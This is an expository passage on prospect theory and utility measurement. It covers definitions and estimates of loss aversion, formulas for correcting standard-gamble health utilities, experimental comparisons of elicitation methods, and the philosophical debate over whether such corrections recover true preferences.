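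The experiment also tested the theory behind the method by replacing the gauge outcome of −€300 with €0, which should leave the gains in the sequence unchanged. The change made no significant difference with the unknown urn. The second gain differed slightly with the known urn (p = 0.055), but the third did not. These results are reassuring, though the correlations between the two sets of answers were only moderate, at 0.52 to 0.69.

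### Several meanings of λ

Prospect theory's formulas represent loss aversion with a single number, λ. Researchers who measure U point by point must decide how to extract that number from a curve, and the Cachan study compared five ways of doing so. It counted students as loss averse if their index was above one and gain-seeking if it was below one, with some allowance for error. Under the two strictest definitions, however, an index below one is not enough to classify someone as gain-seeking.

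| What the index compares | Proposed by | Median | Loss averse | Gain-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disutility of losing x with utility of gaining x | Kahneman and Tversky, 1979 | 1.69 | 39 | 8 |
| Slope at −x with slope at x | Wakker and Tversky, 1993 | 1.48 | 30 | 6 |
| Slopes just below and just above zero | Köbberling and Wakker, 2005 | 2.54 | 35 | 12 |
| Smallest average slope for losses with largest for gains | Neilson, 2002 | 0.74 | 15 | 2 |
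| Smallest slope for losses with largest for gains | Bowman and colleagues, 1999 | 0.43 | 13 | 1 |

Every row uses the same answers. The last two medians are below one because these definitions compare the flattest part of the loss curve with the steepest part of the gain curve. If utility flattens out for large losses, a person can dislike every loss more than she likes an equal gain and still not count as loss averse under these definitions. The two definitions left most of the students unclassified, and Abdellaoui and colleagues consider them too strict for empirical work.

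Even the more common definitions of loss aversion can give very different results for the same person. One student had a median index of 2.34 under the 1979 definition but 0.37 under the definition that uses only the slopes near zero. For another student, the two values were 2.53 and 56. The ratio of slopes near zero depends on two very small amounts, so a minor error in either can change it enormously. The mean of this ratio across the students was 8.27.

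A ratio of amounts differs from a ratio of utilities. In Cachan, a gain had to be about 1.93 times as large as a loss to match it in utility. Because each extra franc gained added less utility, the ratio of utilities is smaller. With the fitted power of 0.75 for gains, it is 1.93^0.75, so losing 1,000 francs was about 1.64 times as bad as gaining 1,000 francs was good.

The 1992 formula gives the same λ in any unit of money only because gains and losses have the same power, 0.88. Suppose the powers are 0.75 for gains and 0.90 for losses, and that losing $1 is twice as bad as gaining $1 is good. Then losing one cent is exactly as bad as gaining one cent is good, and losing $100 is four times as bad as gaining $100 is good. λ would therefore be 1 for an analyst working in cents and 2 for one working in dollars. Comparing the slopes at zero doesn't resolve this, because both are infinite. Anyone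 who uses a published λ therefore also needs its definition, utility function and unit of money.

### How large loss aversion is

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates of loss aversion from 150 articles published or circulated between 1992 and 2017. The mean estimate was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Few features of a study's design were strongly related to the size of its estimate.

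Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) summarises two smaller reviews that found lower figures. Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) covered 33 studies of brand choice and estimated λ at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) covered 17 studies of lotteries with gains and losses, which are closer to the questions used to measure utility, and estimated λ at only 1.31. All three reviews found that losses count for more than gains on average, but the size of the effect is less settled than the narrow interval around 1.955 suggests.

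Several researchers have argued that loss aversion weakens or disappears when people can lose only a little money. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon replied in 2023 that loss aversion, as prospect theory defines it, is robust to the size of the stakes.

The Cachan data are mixed on whether loss aversion grows with the amounts at stake. On the 1979 definition, the median index fell from 1.97 for the smallest amounts to 1.69 for the largest, the opposite of what the critics would expect. On the definition that compares slopes at −x and x, size made no difference. But in the check with four gambles, the students demanded a better chance of winning as the amounts grew, which suggests that the method had understated their aversion to the larger losses. The smallest loss on the fitted curve was about 340 francs, or €55, so the experiment provides little evidence about gambles for a few euros.

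### Differences between people

Loss aversion varied widely between individuals. On the 1979 definition, the middle half of the Cachan students had values between 1.19 and 2.34, but one student had 0.30 and another about 7. In Rotterdam, the middle half ranged from 1.06 to 5.59 when probabilities were known. Thirteen of the 72 students there had a ratio of x1 to y1 below one, which means that gains affected them more than losses did.

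Students may be a fairly uniform group. Jonathan Chapman and coauthors found that about a quarter of college-aged laboratory samples were gain-seeking, a substantially smaller share than among US adults. An earlier experiment by Schmidt and Traub, which used the slope comparison, classified 33% of participants as loss averse and 24% as gain-seeking.

Some of this spread is noise. When the Rotterdam students faced a repeated choice close to their point of indifference, they chose the same option only 64% of the time. But when the researchers measured the fourth gain in the sequence a second time, the two sets of answers had a rank correlation above 0.9. The students' answers were fairly stable within a session, although this does not show whether they would have been the same a month later.

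Probability weights vary between students too. In Cachan, one student gave a weight of one half to a 0.40 chance of a gain, while another gave that weight to a 0.80 chance. It is also unsafe to measure only gains and assume that losses mirror them. The power for gains and the power for losses had a correlation of 0.39 across students, and when Abdellaoui and colleagues used each student's power for gains as the power for losses, they misclassified a third of the students on the 1979 definition.

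These differences affect the answers to a standard question. Suppose two people have linear utility and the 1992 weights, but one has a λ of 1.19 and the other 2.34, the 25th and 75th percentiles in Cachan. Each is asked what chance of $100 would be as good as $50 for sure. If both treat the $50 as theirs, the first says 59% and the second 80%, although $50 has a utility of 0.5 for both.

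## Correcting answers already collected

A hospital that has already asked 500 patients standard-gamble questions cannot easily run the trade-off method with each of them. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposes a way to correct the existing answers. The method replaces the expected-utility formula with formulas from prospect theory, using Tversky and Kahneman's median values for probability weighting and loss aversion. In the paper's experiment, this brought the average answers to the two standard questions into agreement. But it can make the utilities less accurate for someone whose probability weights or loss aversion are far from the median.

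### The correction formulas

Set the utility of the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0, and let s be the utility of the sure outcome. Suppose a patient says that a chance p of the best outcome is as good as the sure outcome, and treats the sure outcome as the reference point. Prospect theory's formula for mixed lotteries then gives

s = s + w+(p) × (1 − s) − λ × w−(1 − p) × s.

The s on each side cancels, so the weighted gain must balance the weighted loss:

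w+(p) × (1 − s) = λ × w−(1 − p) × s.

Solving for s gives the correction:

s = w+(p) / [w+(p) + λ × w−(1 − p)].

For an answer of 0.80, the 1992 parameters give w+(0.80) = 0.607 and w−(0.20) = 0.257. With λ = 2.25, s is 0.607 / (0.607 + 0.578) = 0.51, whereas an analyst who assumed expected utility would have recorded 0.80.

The formula is easier to follow in odds. If the patient weighted probabilities correctly, the correction would just divide the odds by λ. An answer of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1, which become 1.78 to 1, or a utility of 0.64. Probability weighting accounts for the remaining drop from 0.64 to 0.51.

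Other reference points lead to other formulas. If the patient's reference point is the worst outcome, all the outcomes are gains and s = w+(p). If it is the best outcome, the sure outcome is a loss of 1 − s, and the lottery is a loss of 1 with weight w−(1 − p). Since λ multiplies both losses, it cancels, and s = 1 − w−(1 − p). The table applies each formula with the 1992 parameters.

| Stated probability | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
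|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility under expected utility | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Reference point: sure outcome | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Reference point: worst outcome | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Reference point: best outcome | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Depending on the reference point, an answer of 0.80 can be corrected to anything from 0.51 to 0.74. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker use the sure outcome as the reference point for probability-equivalence questions and the worst outcome for certainty-equivalence questions. In certainty-equivalence questions, the corrected utility of the sure amount is therefore w+(p).

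The correction also magnifies small differences near certainty. With the sure outcome as the reference point, 0.95 becomes 0.76 and 0.99 becomes 0.91, so a difference of 0.04 between two answers grows to 0.15. Many people give answers in this range when asked about health, and few of them can say whether they mean 95% or 99%.

### The 2001 experiment

Fifty-one people took part in the experiment that accompanied the proposal. The analysis excluded two who refused to make any trade-offs and one other participant. The remaining 48 each answered questions about years of life by three methods. They built a six-step trade-off sequence starting from zero years, gave certainty equivalents for five lotteries, and gave probability equivalents for five sure outcomes. Half answered the certainty-equivalence questions before the probability-equivalence questions, and the other half did the reverse.

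Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker report that the corrections removed the discrepancies between the two standard methods. The participants' answers are public, so we can see how. The list omits the amounts in the questions, but we can infer them from the answers of participant 44, whom the analysis left out. This person's certainty equivalents for chances of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% were 4, 10, 20, 30 and 36 years, which are exactly the average payoffs if the prize was 40 years. Their probability equivalents were 0.12, 0.25, 0.37, 0.62 and 0.87. The sure outcomes were almost certainly 5, 10, 15, 25 and 35 years, because dividing those by 40 and rounding down gives these probabilities.

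On that reading, the median answers of the other 48 participants give the following utilities, where immediate death is 0 and 40 years is 1. The certainty equivalence figures are linear interpolations between the median answers.

| Years of life | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability equivalence, uncorrected | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Certainty equivalence, uncorrected | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
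| Probability equivalence, corrected | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Certainty equivalence, corrected | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

The uncorrected utilities of five years differ by 0.24, and the corrected ones by only 0.02, even though Tversky and Kahneman estimated the correction's parameters from other people's choices about money.

The trade-off answers provide a further check, since the other two methods could agree and both be wrong. The median trade-off sequence was 0, 2, 5, 8, 12, 16.5 and 23 years, which puts the utility of 8 years halfway between those of 0 and 23 years, or at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the same scale, correction changes the utility of 8 years from 0.59 to 0.50 with probability equivalence and from 0.31 to 0.48 with certainty equivalence. All three methods then nearly agree, although these calculations use group medians and are much rougher than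 a statistical analysis.

The two methods agree less well for individual participants. For the utility of 15 years, probability equivalence gave a higher figure than certainty equivalence for 35 of the 48 participants before correction. After correction, it was higher for 22 and lower for 26, so it no longer tended to give the higher figure. But the median gap between a participant's two figures fell only from 0.18 to 0.11. The correction narrowed the gap for 30 participants, widened it for 12 and made almost no difference for the other six.

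### Two participants

The correction works fairly well for participant 25, who wanted a 50% chance of 40 years in exchange for a sure 5 years, and an 80% chance in exchange for a sure 15. It lowers the utility of 5 years from 0.50 to 0.29 and that of 15 years from 0.80 to 0.51. The same person's certainty equivalents, after their own correction, imply utilities of 0.21 and 0.49.

The trade-off sequence for participant 25 was 0, 4, 8, 13, 19, 24 and 30 years. The sequence stops short of 40 years, so the comparison needs a different scale, such as one on which 25 years has a utility of 1. On that scale, the trade-off answers give 5 years a utility of 0.24 and 15 years 0.65. The probability equivalents give 0.53 and 0.84 before correction and 0.38 and 0.67 after it. The correction therefore removes about half the error for 5 years and nearly all of it for 15 years.

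The same formula does harm for participant 3, whose trade-off sequence was 0, 7, 13, 20, 28, 35 and 45 years, which covers the whole range up to 40.

| Years for certain | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of 40 years | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Corrected utility | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Trade-off utility | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

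The raw answers are all within 0.06 of the trade-off utilities. After correction, the utility of 25 years is 0.35 instead of 0.66.

Participant 3 may have followed expected utility, with a nearly straight utility function. Or this person may have calculated average payoffs and rounded them, since 5, 10, 15, 25 and 35 are 12.5%, 25%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5% of 40. Either way, the answers contained little loss aversion or probability weighting to remove. An analyst could have noticed this without the trade-off method, because the two standard questions produced nearly the same utility for 15 years, 0.40 and 0.41.

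### Correcting chained gambles

Oliver also tested the corrections by checking whether answers to standard gambles are consistent with one another. He recruited 30 people through the London School of Economics email network and paid each £12 for an interview. They stated the minimum chance of success they would need to give up a guaranteed number of years in full health for a risky treatment.

Oliver used three questions to value 10, 20 and 30 years directly, with 40 years as the best outcome of the treatment and immediate death as the worst. Seven further questions replaced one or both of these outcomes with 10, 20 or 30 years. Oliver combined these answers with the direct ones to get second values for the same durations, which should match the first.

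The median respondent wanted a 75% chance of 40 years before giving up 10 years, and a 90% chance before giving up 20. Under expected utility, the utilities of 10 and 20 years are therefore 0.75 and 0.90. Now suppose a failed treatment leaves the patient with 10 years instead of killing them. The chance r of 40 years that is as good as a sure 20 should satisfy

0.90 = r + (1 − r) × 0.75,

so r should be 0.60. Earlier studies, and Oliver's, found that people tend to ask for more than expected utility predicts when the bad outcome changes in this way.

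Loss aversion could explain why. When the best and worst outcomes do not have utilities of 1 and 0, the correction becomes

s = [w+(p) × u(best) + λ × w−(1 − p) × u(worst)] / [w+(p) + λ × w−(1 − p)].

With λ = 2.25 and no probability weighting, the first two utilities fall to 0.57 and 0.80, and the formula predicts an r of 0.72. The person sees 10 years as a loss compared with the sure 20, so they want better odds than expected utility predicts, even though death is no longer possible.

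Oliver calculated the utilities in six ways, using the 1992 parameters. For each way, he made seven comparisons to test whether the direct and chained values differed.

| Calculation | Significant differences out of seven |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 3 |
| Expected-utility formula with weights in place of probabilities | 5 |
| Prospect theory with weights and loss aversion | 3 |
| Prospect theory with weights only | 5 |
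| Prospect theory with loss aversion only | 1 |
| Prospect theory with loss aversion, and weights only for chances up to 0.1 or from 0.9 | 6 |

Only the calculation with loss aversion and no probability weighting improved on expected utility. Even then, the direct and chained values of 20 years disagreed when the bad outcome was 10 years, as in the example. Oliver cites an earlier study in which Bleichrodt also found that correcting for probability weighting alone made the standard gamble less consistent.

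Thirty respondents are too few to establish that two values are equal, and a calculation that spreads the values more widely can make a real difference harder to detect. Oliver suggested that weights estimated from choices about money might not apply to choices about length of life, or that probability weighting might not distort the standard gamble at all. For practical use, he suggested correcting for loss aversion but not for probability weighting.

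The answers from the 2001 experiment count against that advice. Correcting only for loss aversion brings the two standard methods fairly close to each other, but both then disagree with the trade-off method. For 5, 10, 15, 25 and 35 years, the corrected probability-equivalence utilities are 0.21, 0.40, 0.51, 0.80 and 0.96, and the uncorrected certainty-equivalence utilities are 0.14, 0.38, 0.59, 0.83 and 0.95. On a scale from 0 to 23 years, these methods give 8 years a utility of 0.44 and 0.31 respectively, while the trade-off method gives 0.50. Only the full correction brings all three together. Oliver had no trade-off answers, so his test could detect inconsistency but could not show which set of utilities was right.

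### Five methods after correction

The Murcia experiment was a harder test of the corrections because it used five methods. Bleichrodt and colleagues applied prospect theory to the students' answers, once with the 1992 parameters and once with parameters fitted to each student.

The table uses the median answers for the milder health state, when it lasted 24 years, as an example. The first two utility columns count every year equally. The last uses the median fitted parameters, which make later years count for less.

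| What the students stated | Median answer | Expected utility | 1992 parameters | Fitted parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of 24 healthy years as good as the sure state | 68% | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Years in the state as good as that lottery | 27 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Healthy years that make the lottery as good as the sure state | 28 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Chance of 24 healthy years as good as a 35% chance of the state | 17% | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
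| Healthy years at a 35% chance as good as the same chance of the state | 11 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Under expected utility, the three methods with a sure outcome give utilities between 0.60 and 0.79. Correcting the answers with the 1992 parameters lowers these utilities to between 0.40 and 0.47, close to the 0.46 from the last method, in which the weights cancel. The corrections therefore work as intended for questions with a sure outcome.

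The corrections fail for the fourth method, where students matched one chance with another. Bleichrodt and colleagues take death as the reference point for this method, so the corrected utility is w+(0.17) / w+(0.35). The 1992 weighting function raises 17% to 24% but leaves 35% almost unchanged, which increases the ratio from 0.49 to 0.70. If these students did not overweight chances of 10% to 20%, as Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect, the correction adjusted for a bias they did not have. No assumption about the value of later years can fix this, because both lotteries involve the same 24 years.

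The statistical tests show a similar pattern. The five methods allow ten pairwise comparisons for each of two health states at each of three durations, or 60 in all. Under expected utility with every year counted equally, 44 of the 60 differences were significant. Allowing for curved utility raised the number to 45. The 1992 parameters reduced it to 33, and the fitted parameters to 15.

The last figure overstates how well prospect theory fits, because Bleichrodt and colleagues chose each student's parameters to make the methods agree. They therefore also applied the median fitted parameters to every student. This version fitted best for between 41% and 80% of the students, depending on the health state and duration. Prospect theory with the 1992 parameters fitted best for at most 16%. Models without loss aversion also did worse, including rank-dependent utility and two models in which people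 use a different utility function when a sure outcome is available.

The 1992 parameters seem to have overstated these students' loss aversion and probability weighting. The median fitted λ was between 1.53 and 2.13, and the weighting curve for gains was closer to a straight line than the 1992 curve. After correction with the 1992 parameters, certainty equivalence generally gave higher utilities than probability equivalence, the reverse of the original discrepancy. In 2001, correction with the same parameters had made the two methods agree.

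All the students used the five methods in the same order, which may have affected the results. Bleichrodt and colleagues excluded 19 of the 65 students from the analysis of the worse state, because at some point those students preferred fewer years in it to more. They warn that agreement between methods suggests, but does not prove, that a theory has found people's true preferences.

### The time trade-off as a benchmark

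Health researchers also use a question that involves no risk. In the time trade-off, a person states how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period in a health state. If 10 healthy years are as good as 20 years with the illness, the usual calculation gives the illness a utility of 10/20, or 0.5. (Despite the similar name, this has nothing to do with Wakker and Deneffe's trade-off method.)

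Time trade-off answers are an imperfect standard for judging corrected gambles. Probability weighting cannot distort them, because the question states no probabilities, but they have other biases. The calculation counts every year equally. If later years count for less, so that the utility of T years is T^0.73, an answer recorded as 0.5 implies a utility of 0.5^0.73, or 0.60. On the other hand, people who dislike giving up years of life will trade away too few of them, which makes the recorded utility too high.

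Standard gambles and time trade-offs give systematically different utilities. *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities and standard gamble utilities* (Bleichrodt, 2002) argues that this is partly because departures from expected utility bias the answers. The usual explanation, that time trade-offs ignore the declining value of later years, is therefore incomplete.

In *Correcting Biases in Standard Gamble and Time Tradeoff Utilities*, Van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004) asked 45 healthy people to value six states of rheumatoid arthritis by both methods and tried various corrections. Correcting the time trade-off scores for the declining value of later years made little difference. The researchers argue that time trade-off scores are too high overall, because the only bias that lowers them is small. If so, corrected standard gamble scores that match uncorrected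 time trade-off scores may also be too high, so the match is weak evidence that the correction worked.

### Whose parameters to use

The 1992 parameters come from 25 students choosing between sums of money. Harrison and Swarthout complain that much of the literature either estimates only some of prospect theory's parameters or borrows them from earlier studies. The 2001 correction borrows all of them, and its inventors write that it "speculates on the biases and their sizes".

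Changing λ alone makes a noticeable difference. With the 1992 weights, an answer of 0.80 becomes 0.51 if λ is 2.25, 0.55 if λ is 1.955 (the mean from Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis), and 0.64 if λ is 1.31 (the estimate from the smaller review of lottery studies).

An estimate of loss aversion can be wrong even when it comes from a large, representative survey. David Blake, Edmund Cannon and Douglas Wright surveyed just over 4,000 people in the United Kingdom and estimated that losing £500 was 2.41 times as bad as gaining £500 was good. *Correction* (Blake, Cannon and Wright, 2025) reports a coding error and lowers the ratio to 1.80. If someone had used 2.41 to correct an answer of 0.80, switching to 1.80 would raise the corrected utility from 0.50 to 0.57.

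It is also unclear whether estimates of loss aversion for money apply to health. Oliver thought λ might be higher for health, since people may regard a loss of health as especially bad. The students in Murcia seemed less loss averse than the 1992 estimate implies. It would be safer to estimate the parameters from a sample of the same population, using questions about the same kind of outcome, than to guess.

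A researcher with a large set of old answers could collect such parameters from a small group and use the group's medians to correct everyone else's answers. The short certainty-equivalence method of Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon would suit this, although health outcomes would require a way to describe equally clear gains and losses. Using the group's medians would keep a mismatch between populations from distorting the average, but it would not prevent errors for a participant who is 3 away from the average.

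With the 1992 weights, an answer of 0.80 is corrected to 0.67 for a patient whose λ is at the 25th percentile in the Cachan experiment and to 0.50 for one at the 75th. Applying the same correction to everyone would give both patients the same utility.

An analyst also has to decide whether to correct each answer or only the group's average. The results differ because the correction formula is not linear. Suppose one patient answers 0.60 and another answers 1, refusing to take any risk. Their average is 0.80, which the correction lowers to 0.51. Corrected separately, the answers become 0.35 and 1, which average 0.67. Correcting each answer fits prospect theory better, since the theory describes one person's choices, but it leaves every answer of 1 unchanged, so a few patients who reject all risk will pull the average up.

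### What the correction does to health priorities

Health economists often multiply the utility of a health state by the number of years people spend in it to get quality-adjusted life years, which they use to compare treatments. Correcting the utilities can change which treatment ranks higher.

Suppose patients with an illness give a probability equivalent of 0.80. One treatment would cure them for ten years, and another would give them five extra years of life with the illness. With the uncorrected utility of 0.80, the cure is worth 10 × (1 − 0.80), or 2 quality-adjusted life years, and the extra years are worth 5 × 0.80, or 4. With the corrected utility of 0.51, the cure is worth 4.9 and the extra years 2.6.

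Correcting upward bias in utilities therefore favours treatments that restore health over those that extend life in poor health. A health service that adopted the formula would move money between groups of patients, and the amount would depend on the choice of λ and the reference point.

When Bleichrodt and colleagues published the Murcia results in 2007, it was still common in medical decision analysis to ask one of the two standard questions and apply the expected-utility formula. They warned that the resulting utilities would be inconsistent and too high. They also noted that the medical staff who usually collected the answers had neither the time nor the training to resolve contradictions with each patient, and the corrections were meant for such cases.

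### When to correct and when to ask again

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker would use the formulas to correct utilities only when an analyst cannot hold interactive sessions in which the client sees and resolves the inconsistencies. With old survey data, such sessions are nearly always impossible.

The case for correcting is strongest when an analyst needs a group's average utility and the questions compared a lottery with a sure outcome. Both experiments by Bleichrodt and his coauthors support a correction in this case, and the uncorrected utilities are known to be too high. A λ somewhat below 2.25 and milder probability weighting would suit the Murcia answers better than the 1992 values. Since the right values are uncertain, it is sensible to repeat the calculation with different values of λ, such as 1.3 and 2.25, and check whether the same treatment still ranks first.

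Correcting answers that compare two lotteries requires more caution. Bleichrodt and colleagues do not recommend expected utility for these answers, but their results support the 1992 weights even less. Applying those weights moved the results of one of the two methods far from those of all the others.

Average parameters are a poor guide to a single client. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest asking by several methods and offer three combinations for health. The first, probability equivalence and the version that matches two chances, requires no assumption about the value of later years. The second, certainty equivalence and both methods that compare lotteries, appears to avoid loss aversion. The third combines the two methods in which people adjust the healthy years in a lottery, one with a sure outcome and one without. These gave the largest differences, so they are the most likely to reveal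 a problem.

If the methods agree, as they did for participant 3, the analyst can leave the answers uncorrected. If they disagree, Bleichrodt and colleagues would first check whether the difference changes the recommendation, which it often will not. If it does and the client is no longer available, they would check whether the answers resemble the pattern in Murcia. If so, they prefer prospect theory with their median parameters to expected utility, even though this treats every client as having the same preferences.

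If the client is still available, asking new trade-off questions is better than correcting the old answers. Wakker and Deneffe's method takes more effort, but the effort is justified when a decision about surgery depends on whether a utility is 0.50 or 0.67. New questions are also worthwhile when the original answers were close to 1, where the correction magnifies rounding errors, or when nobody recorded how the question was worded and the reference point is a guess.

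## Deciding whether to correct at all

Suppose a patient says she would accept an operation only if it had at least an 80% chance of restoring full health, with death as the alternative. With the 1992 parameters, the correction formula lowers the utility of living with her illness from 0.80 to 0.51. A doctor who maximises the patient's expected utility would then recommend an operation with a 60% chance of success, which she has said she would refuse. This may be good advice if loss aversion and probability weighting distorted her answer, but if they are part of what she cares about, the doctor is overruling her.

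Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker regard the departures from expected utility as errors. Others argue that weighting probabilities can be rational, that there may be no consistent preferences for a formula to recover, or that the departures arise because people find the questions difficult, not from any attitude to risk.

### Errors that a client would want to fix

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise the idea that analysts should remove mistakes from people's choices to find their underlying preferences. They quote Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, who blame inconsistent answers on "deficiencies in our measurement instruments" and would prefer that the client reconsider those answers in an interview.

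The case for treating the departures as errors is clearest when the wording of a question changes the answer. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who already had a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money. Similarly, the patient's 80% depends on her seeing the operation as a gamble with the life she already has. If the question had led her to think of death as the starting point, she would have said about 67%. A doctor seems to have little reason to respect a difference that the patient herself would probably not defend.

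In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage described correcting such an error in his own choices. In a version of Allais's two problems, he had made the usual choices: a sure $500,000 in the first, and a 10% chance of $2.5 million over an 11% chance of $500,000 in the second. He then imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets decided the payoffs. In each problem, tickets 12 to 100 paid the same whichever option he took, so he ignored them. On tickets 1 to 11, both problems offered the same choice, between a sure $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million. He preferred the $500,000, so he reversed his second choice and said he had corrected an error.

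Infante and colleagues reply that Savage only added a third preference to two that already conflicted, then trusted it more than the others. Someone else could reflect just as carefully but keep both original choices and reject the independence condition.

Experiments have found that some people stand by choices that violate the standard conditions, while others revise them. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky reported in 1974 that many students who violated independence continued to do so after reading arguments on both sides. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck reported in 2022 that many people wanted their choices to satisfy the standard conditions and revised those that didn't. If people differ in this way, a formula that assumes everyone would revise will be wrong for some of them. This is a good reason to prefer the interview to a formula, although a client may also give way to an analyst who obviously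 wants a particular answer.

### Weighting as a rational attitude to risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational person doesn't have to average utilities by their probabilities. If x is the better outcome, she values the lottery (x, p; y) at

u(y) + w(p) × [u(x) − u(y)].

The person is sure of getting at least u(y) and has a chance p of improving on it. The function w, which Buchak calls the risk function, determines how much that chance is worth to her. Buchak often uses the example w(p) = p², where an even chance of an improvement is worth only a quarter of the improvement.

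She argues that expected utility leaves no room for a question on which reasonable people can differ: how much a good worst case matters compared with a chance of something better. Someone who has decided how good and how likely each outcome is still has to answer it. Averaging may be sensible for an insurer with thousands of policies, because the good and bad results offset each other, but the patient has only one operation, and if she dies from it, no good result will offset that.

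For two outcomes, Buchak's formula is the same as rank-dependent utility, so the trade-off method gives the correct utilities under her theory. Take the client whose utility for $x is √x, and let w(p) be p². With a fair coin, gauge outcomes of $25 and $64 and a starting outcome of $100, his first answer satisfies

0.25 × [√x1 − 10] = 0.75 × [8 − 5].

This makes √x1 equal to 19, so he says $361. His next two answers are $784 and $1,369, whose square roots are 28 and 37. He is far more cautious than the earlier clients who share his utility function, but his answers lie on the same curve.

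Buchak and a defender of expected utility can therefore agree on the measured utilities, but they disagree about how to combine them with probabilities. If life with the illness has a utility of 0.51, a follower of Buchak would recommend the operation when w(p) is above 0.51, and a defender of expected utility would recommend it when p is above 0.51. The table uses the 1992 weights.

| What the doctor does with the patient's answer of 80% | Recommends the operation if the chance of success exceeds |
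|---|---|
| Takes it at face value | 80% |
| Removes loss aversion and keeps her probability weights | 67% |
| Removes both | 51% |

Buchak's theory has no reference point, so an analyst who follows it has to correct for loss aversion. The theory also doesn't endorse all the probability weighting that Tversky and Kahneman found. It allows one risk function per person, but in their estimates the better outcome of an even chance has a weight of 0.42 when the outcomes are gains and about 0.55 when they are losses. Someone with linear utility would value an even chance of $100 or nothing at $42, but at about $55 if she first received $100 and faced an even chance of losing it. Buchak could accept either attitude as rational, but not both in the same person. Her theory therefore supports a partial correction, and the analyst has to decide which weights to keep.

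Critics of Buchak often point to choices made in stages. Suppose a woman with the 1992 weights prefers Savage's 10% chance of $2.5 million to the 11% chance of $500,000. She then learns that the draw will produce one of tickets 1 to 11. She can keep her gamble, which now gives her ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million, or switch to a sure $500,000. If the larger prize is worth between about 1.05 and 1.38 times as much to her as the smaller one, she will switch, and even pay a little to do so. Before learning this, she would have paid to prevent herself from switching. An expected-utility maximiser never wastes money this way. Buchak's defenders reply that the woman can foresee the switch and plan for it, and that wanting to bind oneself in advance is not obviously irrational.

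Other critics object to the way the theory describes outcomes. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg point out that a lottery prize is not a final outcome, since a person who wins $1 million still faces life's other risks. They show that when those risks are included in one natural way, Buchak's own example of a risk function no longer produces the cautious choice in Allais's problem that her theory was meant to defend. Richard Pettigrew would keep expected utility and count a person's feelings about risk as part of each outcome, so that winning nothing after refusing a sure million is worse than simply winning nothing. But this makes utility much harder to measure, because the trade-off method relies on x1 being worth the same in both questions, which may not be true if its value depends on the rest of the lottery.

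For some people, the whole correction may depend on how the dispute about weights is resolved. Harrison and Swarthout found that when they gave students money and then offered a gamble that could take some of it away, most behaved as if they were considering only the final amounts. Rank-dependent utility described these students' choices better than prospect theory did, so there was little loss aversion to remove. Prospect theory did better when people had earned the money they could lose, and a patient's health is probably more like earned money than a gift from an experimenter.

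### Whether there is a preference to recover

Infante and colleagues make the more basic objection that recovering someone's true preferences assumes she would have consistent preferences if she reasoned without error. They say this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychology doesn't explain how the inner agent forms its preferences, and good reasoning may not produce consistent ones.

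"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" describes Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is at the front of the counter. Suppose he had unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control, but the same tastes. He would know exactly how each would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but these facts might not settle which is better for him overall. If they didn't, he could take whichever is at the front without making any mistake in reasoning. The question of what he would choose if he were rational would then have no single answer.

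Infante and colleagues apply the same objection to probability weighting. With the 1992 weights, the difference between certainty and a 99% chance has a weight of 0.088, while the difference between an 11% and a 10% chance has a weight of 0.009. Using the correction formula assumes that this unequal weighting is a mistake, but it is unclear what the mistake is. The respondents have just read the probabilities and could repeat them correctly. They choose as if they had false beliefs about the probabilities, but that doesn't show that they calculated expected utility using such beliefs.

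Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, replies that judgments about what someone would prefer if she reasoned well don't require an inner agent. If a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it and regrets each one, we have good evidence that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were fully rational. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden concede that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they attacked, but maintain their criticism. Hausman's example works because the woman's goals and regrets all support the same conclusion. The patient who wants an 80% chance of success may have no regret or further goal that shows whether 80%, 67% or 51% is right.

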